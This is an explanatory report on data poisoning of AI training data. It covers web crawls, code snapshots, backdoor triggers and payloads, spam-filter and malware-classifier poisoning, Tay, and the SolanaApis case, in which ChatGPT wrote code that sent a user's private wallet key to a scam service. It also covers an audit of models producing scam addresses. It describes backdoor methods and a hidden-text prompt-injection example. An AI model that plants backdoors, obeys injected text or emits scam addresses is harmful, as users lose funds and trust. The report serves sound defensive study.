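# Data poisoning of open datasets and public code: known cases and security risks

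## How public data and code reach a model, and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering material so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. It is possible because developers train AI models on material they neither wrote nor control, such as web pages, encyclopaedia articles, photographs, public code, and users' messages and ratings. Someone who can publish a page or upload a file can, in principle, add to what a future model learns. Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, have widened the problem because they need trillions of words of text, much of it taken from the open internet. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks, that in most cases no single entity controls all the data used to train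 such a model.

They also note that few developers publish key details of their data sources, so the best view of the process comes from those that do. One is the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute that releases its Olmo family of models together with their training data.

### From publication to pretraining

Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away, started one of its regular crawls on 7 August 2026. In a crawl, its software fetches and stores one page after another. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Some 0.7 billion of the addresses, about a third of the total, were new to the archive, so a page does not need to have been archived before to be included. A borscht recipe posted on a small cooking site two days before the crawl began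 could therefore have been collected. Many developers use the archive. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which relays an investigation in *The Atlantic*, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among them.

Developers clean the raw captures before training on them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual process, in which software reduces each page to plain text, removes duplicates (pages that share an address and documents that share their content), and applies rules of thumb to drop unsafe or unsuitable text. These rules are unlikely to catch a recipe written in ordinary prose, even if one sentence in it is false. A later section explains why filters miss poison. Deduplication constrains an attacker somewhat, because it may reduce a thousand identical copies of a page to one,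 but it may not remove reworded copies.

The text that survives cleaning forms a pool, and the developer then decides how much of each kind to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a training mix of about 6 trillion. Its developers select text partly by quality and can repeat text that scores well. So the borscht page may be left out at this stage, or the model may train on it several times.

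Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest training stage, a model learns from a vast body of text or images. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. One page changes the weights by a minute amount. If the page's owner deletes it a week later, the archived copy remains, and so does any effect the page has had on the weights.

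Code on GitHub, the largest public host of software code, reaches a model by a different route. Suppose the same cook writes a short script that converts cups to grams and uploads it there under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how such a file would have reached OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The code came from StarCoder, a collection of permissively licensed GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's folder of files). The developers kept only repositories with at least two stars, which are bookmarks that any account holder can give. They then discarded files in which a single word made up over 30% of the tokens, or the two most common words over 50%. These tests cover licence, popularity and repetition, but not what the code does. Two friends with GitHub accounts could have given the script's repository the stars it needed. If the script had passed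 the other tests too, the smaller OLMo 2 models would have trained on it once, and the largest, which made one and a half passes over the data, once or twice.

### Where post-training data comes from

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent through fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning. These stages use far less data than pretraining, and in different forms. For fine-tuning, developers collect requests with example answers. Preference training needs pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good attempts, so the data consists largely of prompts.

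In the older training method that Vassilev and colleagues use as an illustration, people wrote the sample answers and ranked the alternatives. Ettinger and colleagues' fine-tuning set includes synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning, and their reinforcement learning uses math and coding tasks whose answers a program can check. They also mixed some instruction data and reasoning traces into a 100-billion-token stage between pretraining and post-training, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.

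Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that fine-tuning sets are easier to influence than the pretraining corpus because they are narrower. That is true for anyone with access to them, but most strangers have none unless the developer collects prompts, ratings or example answers from a large crowd. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some developers do this on purpose.

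### Four kinds of source that outsiders can alter

Web crawls are the most open route into a model's training data. An attacker needs only a page that a crawler will find, but cannot control whether that page survives data cleaning.

A dataset index is a dataset published as a list of web addresses, from which each user must download the contents. Large image collections often take this form. The list stays fixed, but the pictures can change because they are controlled by the websites' owners, who can themselves change. Vassilev and colleagues describe the obvious attack, in which someone buys a lapsed domain that is still on the list and serves different content from it. The attacker's content then becomes part of a dataset that researchers already trust.

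A snapshot is a copy of a changing source, such as Wikipedia, frozen at one time and distributed for reuse. Code collections such as StarCoder are snapshots of GitHub. Wikipedia's volunteers may remove a bad edit within minutes, but if the copy is made before they do, the edit stays in the snapshot. An attacker therefore has to make the edit shortly before the copy is made. Later work on real datasets measured how predictable the timing is, for both snapshots and expired domains.

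User submissions are data that people send to a system that keeps learning from them, such as emails marked as spam, suspicious files uploaded to a malware scanner, or conversations with a chatbot. The system receives these directly, without a crawler, and they can affect it within hours.

### What an attacker can aim for

Suppose a developer trains a recipe assistant on one million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, and an attacker plants 200 pages of 250 tokens among them. A poisoned document is one item of training data (a page, an image, a code file) that an attacker has planted or altered. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. In this example, it is 0.02% by number of items (200 in a million) but 0.005% by number of tokens (50,000 in about a billion). Because the two figures differ fourfold for the same attack, a poison rate is hard to interpret without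 its unit.

The prankster might want any of three results.

Someone who filled the 200 pages with scrambled quantities and missing steps would be trying to make the assistant worse at recipes in general. This is called availability poisoning. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it usually shows up in routine testing because accuracy falls broadly.

The pages might instead all state that borscht takes cinnamon. This is targeted poisoning. If it works, anyone who asks about borscht gets the wrong answer, but every other recipe stays correct. General test scores barely change, so a developer who doesn't ask about borscht will not notice.

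The pages might instead contain recipes of every kind in which the words "Odile's kitchen" always occur with cinnamon, in the hope that the model learns the connection. That would be a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger is the word, string or circumstance in the input that sets off the behaviour, here the phrase "Odile's kitchen". The payload is what the model outputs or does when the trigger appears, here the advice to add cinnamon. To measure the result, the prankster sends the finished assistant 500 requests containing the phrase and finds cinnamon in 430 of the answers. The attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model produces the payload, is 86%. If cinnamon appears in 15 of the answers to 500 requests without the phrase, the ordinary rate is 3%, and the gap between 3% and 86% is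 the evidence of a backdoor.

The first published attack of this last kind was BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. It added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels, so the classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into the category the attacker had chosen.

In language models, there is no sharp distinction between the second aim and the third. Vassilev and colleagues' example of targeted poisoning in a chatbot involves queries that contain a trigger word, and "borscht" could also be called a trigger. The practical difference is who uses the trigger. Ordinary users often ask about borscht, but almost nobody types "Odile's kitchen" except the attacker or people the attacker has arranged to do so.

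### Three things that are not poisoning

Attackers pursue all three aims through the model's training. Three other attacks use much the same material, and news reports and even specialists often call them poisoning too.

Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model reads while it is in use. For example, a cooking site might include white text on a white background telling any AI system to recommend the site's cookbook. This can succeed because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart.

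Retrieval means fetching outside text, such as search results, while a model answers. It does not change the model's weights. An attacker who gets a false page to the top of the results can make the model repeat the falsehood, even if the page contains no instructions to the model.

A malicious repository is a public code, model or dataset repository containing code that attacks the developer's computer or tool when it loads the repository. The attack works even if nobody trains a model on the contents. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, model poisoning, for tampering directly with a model's weights and then offering the model for download.

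| | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | Do the weights change? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Material that a developer later trains on | After training, in every copy of the model | Yes | Retraining or repairing the model |
| Prompt injection | Instructions in text that the model reads at work | While the text is in the model's input | No | Keeping the text out of the input |
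| Manipulated retrieval | Claims in pages that a search brings back | When the search returns the page | No | Removing the page from the results |
| Malicious repository | Code that someone downloads | When a computer or tool loads it | No | Deleting the code and cleaning the machine |

The literature does not follow these distinctions consistently. Vassilev and colleagues classify "knowledge base poisoning", the planting of false documents in a collection that a model searches, as prompt injection. Hershkovitz counts the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories" as data poisoning in his summary, but later defines the term as an attack on the training phase. The narrower definition is more useful because the remedies differ so much. Removing a page from a search index takes minutes, but removing its influence from a trained model may require training a new one.

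### One page, two routes

Suppose the author of the borscht recipe added the cinnamon on purpose, and the next spring a chatbot tells a user that borscht takes cinnamon. The same sentence could have reached the user in either of two ways. The page may have been collected in the August crawl, passed the filters and influenced the model during pretraining, or the chatbot may have run a search when the user asked, found the page and paraphrased it.

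Some checks can help establish whether an answer came from training or from a live search. If the page went up after the developer had finished collecting data, the model cannot have been trained on it. If the answer persists with search switched off, it must come from the model's weights, although the model may have learned it from another page. Taking the page down and asking again is of limited help because copies and cached results remain available. These checks also depend on the developer to publish a cut-off date, let users switch off search, and display sources honestly. Outsiders can look for the page in the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3, but not in that of most commercial products.

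Text intended for one route can also reach a model by another. Some site owners now publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few. The injections were presumably meant for assistants visiting the site, but they are now also in an archive that developers use for training.

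### The questions to ask of each case

Experts disagree about how real the danger is, sometimes within a single document. Hershkovitz writes that attacks at the various training stages "remain largely theoretical in deployed LLMs", but he declares in his summary that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning hard to mount in the real world but list three documented cases, all involving systems that kept learning from what users sent them. Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things as a case of poisoning. Four questions help distinguish them.

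1. *Did someone place the material deliberately?* The web is full of errors, jokes and spam that mislead models without anybody intending it. A public admission is the best evidence of intent. Failing that, investigators look for coordination, such as many accounts created together that post variants of one text, or for content that makes sense only if the expected reader is a machine.

2. *Did it enter training data?* Presence in a crawl archive shows only that it could have. Proof means finding the item in the dataset that the developer used, or a confirmation from the developer. When neither is available, researchers can run a statistical test called membership inference, which judges from a model's behaviour whether it saw a given text in training. Such tests can mislead, for example when the texts they compare differ in age or style, and *OLMo-Detect* is a benchmark that tries to control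 for confounding factors. A model that completes a unique, made-up phrase without access to search is stronger evidence.

3. *Did the model change because of it?* The cleanest answer comes from training two models on data that is identical except for the poisoned documents and comparing them. Experiments can do this. For an incident in a commercial product almost nobody can, and the next best thing is a comparison of versions from before and after the material appeared, with search off. A wrong answer alone proves little, as models give wrong answers for many reasons.

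4. *Was anyone harmed?* This takes an identifiable loss, of money, data, security or a working service, and a link from that loss back to what the model produced. An embarrassing screenshot falls short of it, and so does a high attack success rate in a laboratory. The answer can also be yes when the answer to the second question is no: a person who loses money to a false page that a chatbot found by searching has suffered a real harm, and no training data played any part in it.

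## Early attacks through user submissions: spam filters, malware databases and Tay

Spam filters gave strangers an early way to influence a learning system, because users retrained them every day on mail that spammers had written. Malware databases and chatbots later had the same weakness.

### How a spam filter learns from its user

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) proposed giving every email user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. His software counts how often each word occurs in the two resulting piles and calculates how strongly the word indicates spam. Programmers call such filters Bayesian, after the rule of probability that combines the evidence from separate words.

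Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and no word occurs twice in the same message. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain a word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, Graham's formula gives the word a spam probability of *s* / (*s* + 2*h*). Graham doubled *h* to make the filter less likely to mark legitimate mail as spam.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam probability |
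|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 180 | 10 | 0.90 |
| discount | 160 | 20 | 0.80 |
| order | 160 | 20 | 0.80 |
| minutes | 20 | 40 | 0.20 |
| rehearsal | 10 | 45 | 0.10 |

To score a new message, the filter multiplies the spam probabilities of the message's words to get a number *A*, multiplies one minus each probability to get a number *B*, and computes *A* / (*A* + *B*). Graham used only the fifteen words furthest from 0.5 and treated any score above 0.9 as spam. An advertisement whose only informative words are "pills", "discount" and "order" scores 0.99. Adding "rehearsal" lowers the score to 0.94, and adding "minutes" as well lowers it to 0.80, so the message reaches the inbox.

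So far the spammer has changed only the message, which is evasion. The attack becomes data poisoning when the user deletes the message as spam and the filter learns from it, even though the label is correct. Suppose the five-word advertisement arrives 100 times and the user deletes every copy as spam. "Rehearsal" now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, and its spam probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.53. An email from the user's choir that mentions a rehearsal, a discount and a ticket order would have scored 0.64 before the attack. It now scores 0.97 and goes to the spam folder. If the 100 advertisements had left out "rehearsal", the choir's email would have scored 0.78 and arrived.

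### Graham-Cumming's two attacks

By August 2003, spammers were padding their messages with innocent words, but Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a free Bayesian filter called POPFile, tested this tactic more systematically and presented two attacks on his own program at a conference at MIT in early 2004.

In the first test in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through the filter. Most dictionary words are rare in ordinary correspondence, and spammers were the ones adding random words to email, so a randomly chosen word was more likely to have appeared in earlier spam than in legitimate mail.

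For the second attack, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, with different random words in each copy. Each copy also contained a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, so he could see which copies had arrived. He used this feedback to train a second filter, which identified a small set of words that could get a spam message into that one mailbox. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quoted a BBC report that called this second filter "evil". The method worked, but it needed thousands of messages per victim and would fail if the mail program blocked remote images.

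Graham-Cumming called both attacks poisoning, but neither depended on changing what POPFile had learned, so in this report's terms they were evasion. They did weaken one of Graham's arguments for the design, that spammers could not know the names and working vocabulary that make a particular person's mail look innocent. In a 2004 newsgroup post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming reported looking up the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on public pages. His filter treated about 40% of them as purely innocent.

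### Attacks that retrained the filter

Other researchers attacked the training itself. In a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The share of messages marked as spam that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so the filter was marking more legitimate mail as spam.

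POPFile was particularly vulnerable because it counted every repetition of a word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) sent three spam messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times each, and POPFile let all three through. After they corrected the filter, as a careful user would, it began to classify as spam a short, friendly email that it had previously accepted with near certainty. They had chosen the three words to match that email, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often a spammer would succeed by luck. Capping the number of times a word counts in one message would have prevented the attack.

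Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that Bayesian poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". In one experiment that supports this conclusion, he flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, to dilute the evidence against real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages past the filter.

Two years later, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, described an attack that required much less effort. The group trained SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. They assumed that the attacker could send mail that the filter would later train on, but that this mail would always be labelled as spam. The attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussions.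 When they made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A user who loses that much legitimate mail will probably turn off the filter and then receive all the spam.

The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 204 attack messages, or 2%, the attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, so the attacker had written about 86% of the combined text.

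Nelson and colleagues also tested a less noticeable attack on a single expected email, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. With 300 such messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though they tried only 20. A defence that measured how each new message affected accuracy caught all the dictionary-attack messages but could not identify the targeted ones, because the damage would appear only when the bid arrived.

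When the Berkeley paper came out, Justin Mason, who co-wrote the Dalhousie report, said on the SpamBayes mailing list that he had not seen spammers use any of these techniques (Mason, 2008, *interesting paper*). This is one practitioner's impression, and a recipient whose filter slowly deteriorated would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Still, the published cases of retrained Bayesian filters come from researchers attacking their own test systems.

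### False reports to Gmail

Gmail faced a version of the attack in which users, including attackers, supplied the labels. Gmail users can mark a message as spam or report one in the spam folder as "not spam", and Google uses these reports in training. A spammer with many accounts can therefore send spam to them and report it as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues had deliberately excluded this possibility from their experiments, noting that an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate would be more powerful.

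Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in a 2018 blog post, *Attacks against machine learning*, that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the spam filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is good evidence that criminals have tried to poison a major commercial system, because it comes from the company that received the reports, but it is much weaker evidence that they succeeded. Bursztein did not say how many false reports there were, how many passed Google's checks and entered a training set, or whether the amount of spam reaching inboxes changed. He recommended limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute, and testing each new classifier against its predecessor and a fixed set of known examples before release.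 A company that does this could discard most of a campaign before it had any effect. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system for senders, so a shift in one component would not necessarily have let the spam through.

Bursztein counted more attacks as data poisoning than this report does, including a 2017 campaign in which 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. Those ratings could lower the app's ranking directly, without any model learning from them.

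### The mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see whether dozens of antivirus products flag it. Security companies also collect samples from the uploads, so a stranger's file can end up in a malware detector's training data.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples of the family had been uploaded to a malware-sharing site within a short time. The text strings inside the files matched, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all of them had the same compile time, the timestamp that records when a program was built. Criminals building their own versions independently would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The researchers concluded that someone had created the variants by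 running one original file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants did not run, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as part of the ransomware family.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, included the case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, copied it from ATLAS, filed it under "ingest poisoning" and credited McAfee's team.

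The uploads were clearly deliberate, but their purpose is unknown. The uploader may have been someone trying to corrupt detectors, a researcher trying out metame, or a criminal checking which variants the antivirus products missed. No one has published evidence that a vendor trained a model on the files. Surviving drafts of the ATLAS record differ on whether the mutants poisoned the vendors' models or only the dataset that the models use. The vendors' verdicts do not settle the question, because an antivirus product can recognise a slightly altered file by fixed rules or by similarity, without retraining.

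It is also unclear what damage the files would have done. A detector trained on them might have flagged harmless files more often if they resembled the broken variants, or it might have become better at recognising the malware family.

### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Researchers have tested what a more careful attacker could do through the same channel. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, starts from the fact that an attacker who uploads a file to a sharing service does not choose its label, because the security company decides for itself whether the file is malicious.

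The attack therefore uses harmless programs, which the company will correctly label as harmless. The attacker gives each of them the same unusual combination of properties, such as particular values in the part of the file that describes its layout. A classifier trained on enough of these files learns to associate the combination with safe software. Later the attacker gives the same properties to a malicious program, and the classifier labels it harmless. In the terms of the previous section, the combination is the trigger and the "harmless" label is the payload. The "explanation" in the title refers to techniques that estimate how much each property of a file contributes to a classifier's decision. The researchers used these techniques to choose influential properties and tested the method on Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps.

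This solves a problem the VirusTotal uploader would have faced. Mutants of known ransomware still look like ransomware, so training on them mostly teaches a detector to catch more of the same. Harmless files with a hidden pattern attract less attention and push the classifier toward errors that would help a criminal. However, the results come from research datasets, and a commercial product usually has other layers of detection besides its classifier.

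Later work made the backdoor harder to find. A trigger that protects any malicious program is conspicuous, because a defender can use almost any malware sample to search for patterns that flip the classifier's verdict. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) proposed a selective backdoor, based on the assumption that malware authors have no interest in protecting anybody else's malware. Its trigger works only in combination with features of the attacker's own programs, so a defender who tries it on other malware sees nothing unusual. In experiments on Android apps, this backdoor escaped defences that could detect earlier ones. Neither study is evidence that criminals have put such a backdoor into a working antivirus product.

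### What Tay learned

Tay is probably the best-known supposed case of data poisoning, but there is little evidence that it was one. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and otherwise offensive messages, and Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the Tay episode as poisoning. According to ATLAS, Tay used conversations with Twitter users as training data, and a coordinated group exploited this by feeding it abuse, partly through a "repeat after me" command that made it echo whatever they typed. Tay then began to produce similar language unprompted in conversations with other users.

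Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on Tay by a small group that had exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, the head of its research division, wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people. But PCWorld reported that Lee did not say how the attack worked. The magazine wrote that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases it repeated.

Tay could repeat a sentence on command without learning anything from it. Its unprompted messages are better evidence that it learned from users, but they could have come from other sources, such as the earlier part of the same conversation, a store of recent phrases, or offensive text in the data that Microsoft used before the launch. Journalists noticed that Tay gave several users almost identical statements about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and suspected that Microsoft had written them by hand.

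Microsoft could settle whether Tay was poisoned by publishing how the bot updated itself during those 16 hours, or by comparing its answers to the same fresh prompts before and after the attack. Without that evidence, poisoning is only a possibility. The attackers clearly did manipulate Tay on purpose, which embarrassed Microsoft and exposed users to abuse.

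## The SolanaApis fraud: scam code spread on GitHub

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running a program that ChatGPT had written for him. The program sent his wallet key to SolanaApis, a fake trading service that its operators had promoted on GitHub and other developer sites. Judging by the evidence, ChatGPT more likely found the service through a live web search than in its training data, though security specialists called the case data poisoning.

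### How the trader lost his money

The trader wanted a bot to promote and trade tokens on Solana, a blockchain where people create and exchange cryptocurrencies. He later published the whole conversation, and *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reconstruct what happened.

He first asked for a Python script to buy a particular token. ChatGPT wrote one for Ethereum. When he said he needed Solana, a different blockchain, it wrote a general script that used a legitimate Solana library and left him to fill in the trading platform. Neither script contained a malicious address. He then said the script had to buy the token from Pump.fun, a popular and legitimate trading platform.

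Pump.fun had no official API for trading (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Other companies offered unofficial ones, and fraudsters imitated them. ChatGPT's third script sent the user's private key to SolanaApis as part of its purchase request. A comment in the code told him to replace the placeholder with his actual key.

A private key is the secret number that authorises payments from a wallet, so anyone who has it can take everything in the wallet. A legitimate trading service never asks for it. The user's own computer signs each transaction with the key and sends only the signature, which the service can check against a matching public key. An experienced programmer would probably have recognised the request for the key as a sign of fraud.

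The script did not run at first. The trader pasted the error messages into the chat, and ChatGPT revised the code over several rounds until it worked. He ran it, and within 30 minutes the thief had emptied the wallet. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the trader had used his main wallet instead of a separate test wallet, and said that it is easy to make mistakes in a hurry. He reported the conversation to OpenAI and a fraudulent repository to GitHub, which soon removed it. BornCity's *ChatGPT* (2024), a blog post from the same week, relayed a claim that the thief's wallet had held up to $75,000. If so, there were probably other victims, though they may not have used ChatGPT.

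### The campaign behind the address

Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, investigated the fake service after the theft. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reports that he found its domain had been registered about two months earlier and that the site consisted only of documentation and code repositories. Another security firm, Scam Sniffer, traced several recent repositories to a single GitHub account named after the service.

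Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down fraudulent websites, reported the following summer that the operators had promoted the service through blog tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories (Rashid, 2025, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*). Several fake GitHub accounts shared the same trading bot with the malicious API inside it. These accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures, linked social media accounts and a believable record of coding activity. Chen and colleagues also found documentation for the service on Postman, a site where developers publish and test APIs, on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and on the blogging site Medium.

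The documentation's wording also helped, because it described buying tokens from Pump.fun on Solana in nearly the same words as the trader's request. Legitimate services required more programming, since the user's software had to sign the transaction and send it to the blockchain. The fake service offered to do everything in a single API request, so it looked like the simplest answer to his question.

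The service was still online in August 2025, nine months after the theft. Its operators had moved it to a new domain with almost the same name.

#### Copies in other people's projects

Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of these projects showed signs of being built with AI coding tools, including Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Rashid writes that the copies are now "feeding back into the training loop".

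The route he describes is plausible. A developer finds the bot on GitHub, or gets the code from an assistant, and publishes a project that contains it. A company later collects public code, including that project, to train a new model. The copy is harder to recognise than the original because it sits in the account of a real person with no connection to the fraud. The copies remain even if GitHub deletes the fake accounts. Deduplication can miss copies that developers have adapted, and filters like those used for OLMo 2's code would not have checked for a fraudulent address.

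But Rashid does not identify a training set that contains any of the five projects, or a model that learned the address from them. The five developers were also victims and did not publish the code to influence a model. If a later model learned the address from their projects, the fraudsters would have benefited from copies they had not published themselves.

### Training data or a live search?

Yu Xian said that AI poisoning had turned from a theoretical risk into a real one. Scam Sniffer said that scammers were polluting AI training data with harmful code, and heise online also blamed training data. CryptoSlate's editor disagreed in a note added to its article. The screenshot of the conversation showed a "sources" section, so the editor concluded that ChatGPT had run a web search and failed to recognise a scam link in the results.

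The timing supports the editor. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT's search feature on 31 October, three weeks before the theft. According to the announcement, reproduced in Price (2024), *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Search, Now Available to ChatGPT Plus Users*, ChatGPT can search without being asked, so the trader may not have asked for a search. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes a Sources button below a reply that opens a list of the pages used. At the time, only subscribers to certain paid plans and people who had joined a waiting list for an earlier test version had the feature. OpenAI opened search to everyone else in mid-December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024).

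The domain's age is a stronger argument. If Yu Xian's date is right, the fraudsters registered it around September 2024. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the training cutoff of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. devicebase's *Deeper understanding and analysis of image uploads* (2025), a copy of an OpenAI release note, says that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, but only in January 2025. All three cutoffs are earlier than the registration date, so GPT-4o's pretraining data could not have included documentation for a service on that domain.

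This does not completely rule out training. Post-training may include data from after the published cutoff, and a domain can have had an earlier owner. BornCity gives the version only as "ChatGPT 4.0", which could mean more than one model. The model may also have invented the address. Fraudsters choose names that sound right, and a model asked for a Solana API might produce the same name on its own.

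Chen and colleagues use this case to introduce their study of what models have absorbed in training, but they do not discuss the sources panel when describing the case. They attribute the recommendation to the close match between the documentation and the trader's keywords. Search engines also look for such matches, so the explanation fits a live search at least as well.

OpenAI could settle the question with its record of the conversation, which should show whether ChatGPT ran a search before writing the third script and which pages it retrieved. If it retrieved the fake documentation, and the code there matched the script, search would be the cause. Without the record, the next best test would be repeating the requests on the same version of the model with search switched off. If the address never appeared, training would be an unlikely explanation. If the address did appear, the model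 might still have guessed it rather than learned it in training.

On present evidence, the fraudsters placed the material deliberately and the trader suffered a loss, but nobody has shown that the material entered ChatGPT's training data or changed the model. Netcraft saw a similar failure in Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions with a language model. When asked for Wells Fargo's login address, Perplexity put a fake Wells Fargo page at the top of its answer.

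### The Scam2Prompt audit

Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto built an automated audit called Scam2Prompt to test whether models also produce scam addresses when they cannot search. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

They started with two public lists of scam sites, maintained by the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask and the security company PhishFort. The lists held about 307,000 entries, counting duplicates. Many of the sites were offline, but the group's software could still read 28,570 pages. It extracted the visible text of each page and gave it to a language model, which wrote short programming requests related to the page. Four models then wrote code for the requests: GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek-V3. In some pairings, the same model wrote both the request and the code.

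The software extracted every web address from the resulting code and checked each one with ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup, three services that detect malicious sites. A program counted as malicious if any of the three flagged an address in it. This rule catches more scams than requiring all three to agree, but a false alarm from any one service is enough to mark a harmless program as malicious.

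The audit used about 265,000 requests. Three models wrote the requests and four wrote the code, which gave twelve pairings. The share of malicious programs ranged from 3.19% to 5.94% across the pairings and averaged 4.24%. In total, a detector flagged an address in about 43,800 of the 1.06 million programs.

The models generated most of these programs at a setting that made their answers as repeatable as the hosting services allowed. When the group repeated part of the audit with more randomness, the rates were between 4.19% and 5.09%, so the result did not depend on that setting.

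The 4.24% applies to requests about the subjects and services that scammers advertise, so it does not mean that one in 24 of all programs written by AI assistants contains a scam address. Chen and colleagues told the request-writing models to produce prompts likely to lead a language model to a particular scam page, and to use several keywords from that page. A developer who asks for a function to sort a list would not face the same risk.

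Of the 3,150 requests for which all four models wrote malicious code, 1,991 explicitly mentioned a known scam address or domain. A model that repeated one from the request still failed to warn the user, but it did not need to have learned it in training.

### A benchmark made from the worst cases

The group then built a test for newer models. They took the 1,159 requests that named no known scam address but had led all four models to write malicious code, and added a random 400 of those that did name one. Three of the researchers read all of them and removed 182 that were not programming tasks, such as requests to summarise a page. Of the 1,377 prompts left, 342 name a scam address. About half concern cryptocurrency and related technology. Others ask for code to check a passenger in for a flight or connect a shop to a payment service.

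Chen and colleagues gave these prompts to seven models released in 2025. The second column of the table shows malicious programs as a share of all 1,377 prompts. The last column leaves out prompts for which the model did not complete a program.

| Model | Malicious, all prompts | Refused by content filter | Malicious, completed programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
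| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. On the 637 prompts that every model completed, it wrote malicious code for 22.3%, compared with 25.6% for GPT-5, a difference that could be due to chance. A later training cutoff did not clearly help or hurt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were near opposite ends of the table despite having the same published cutoff, January 2025.

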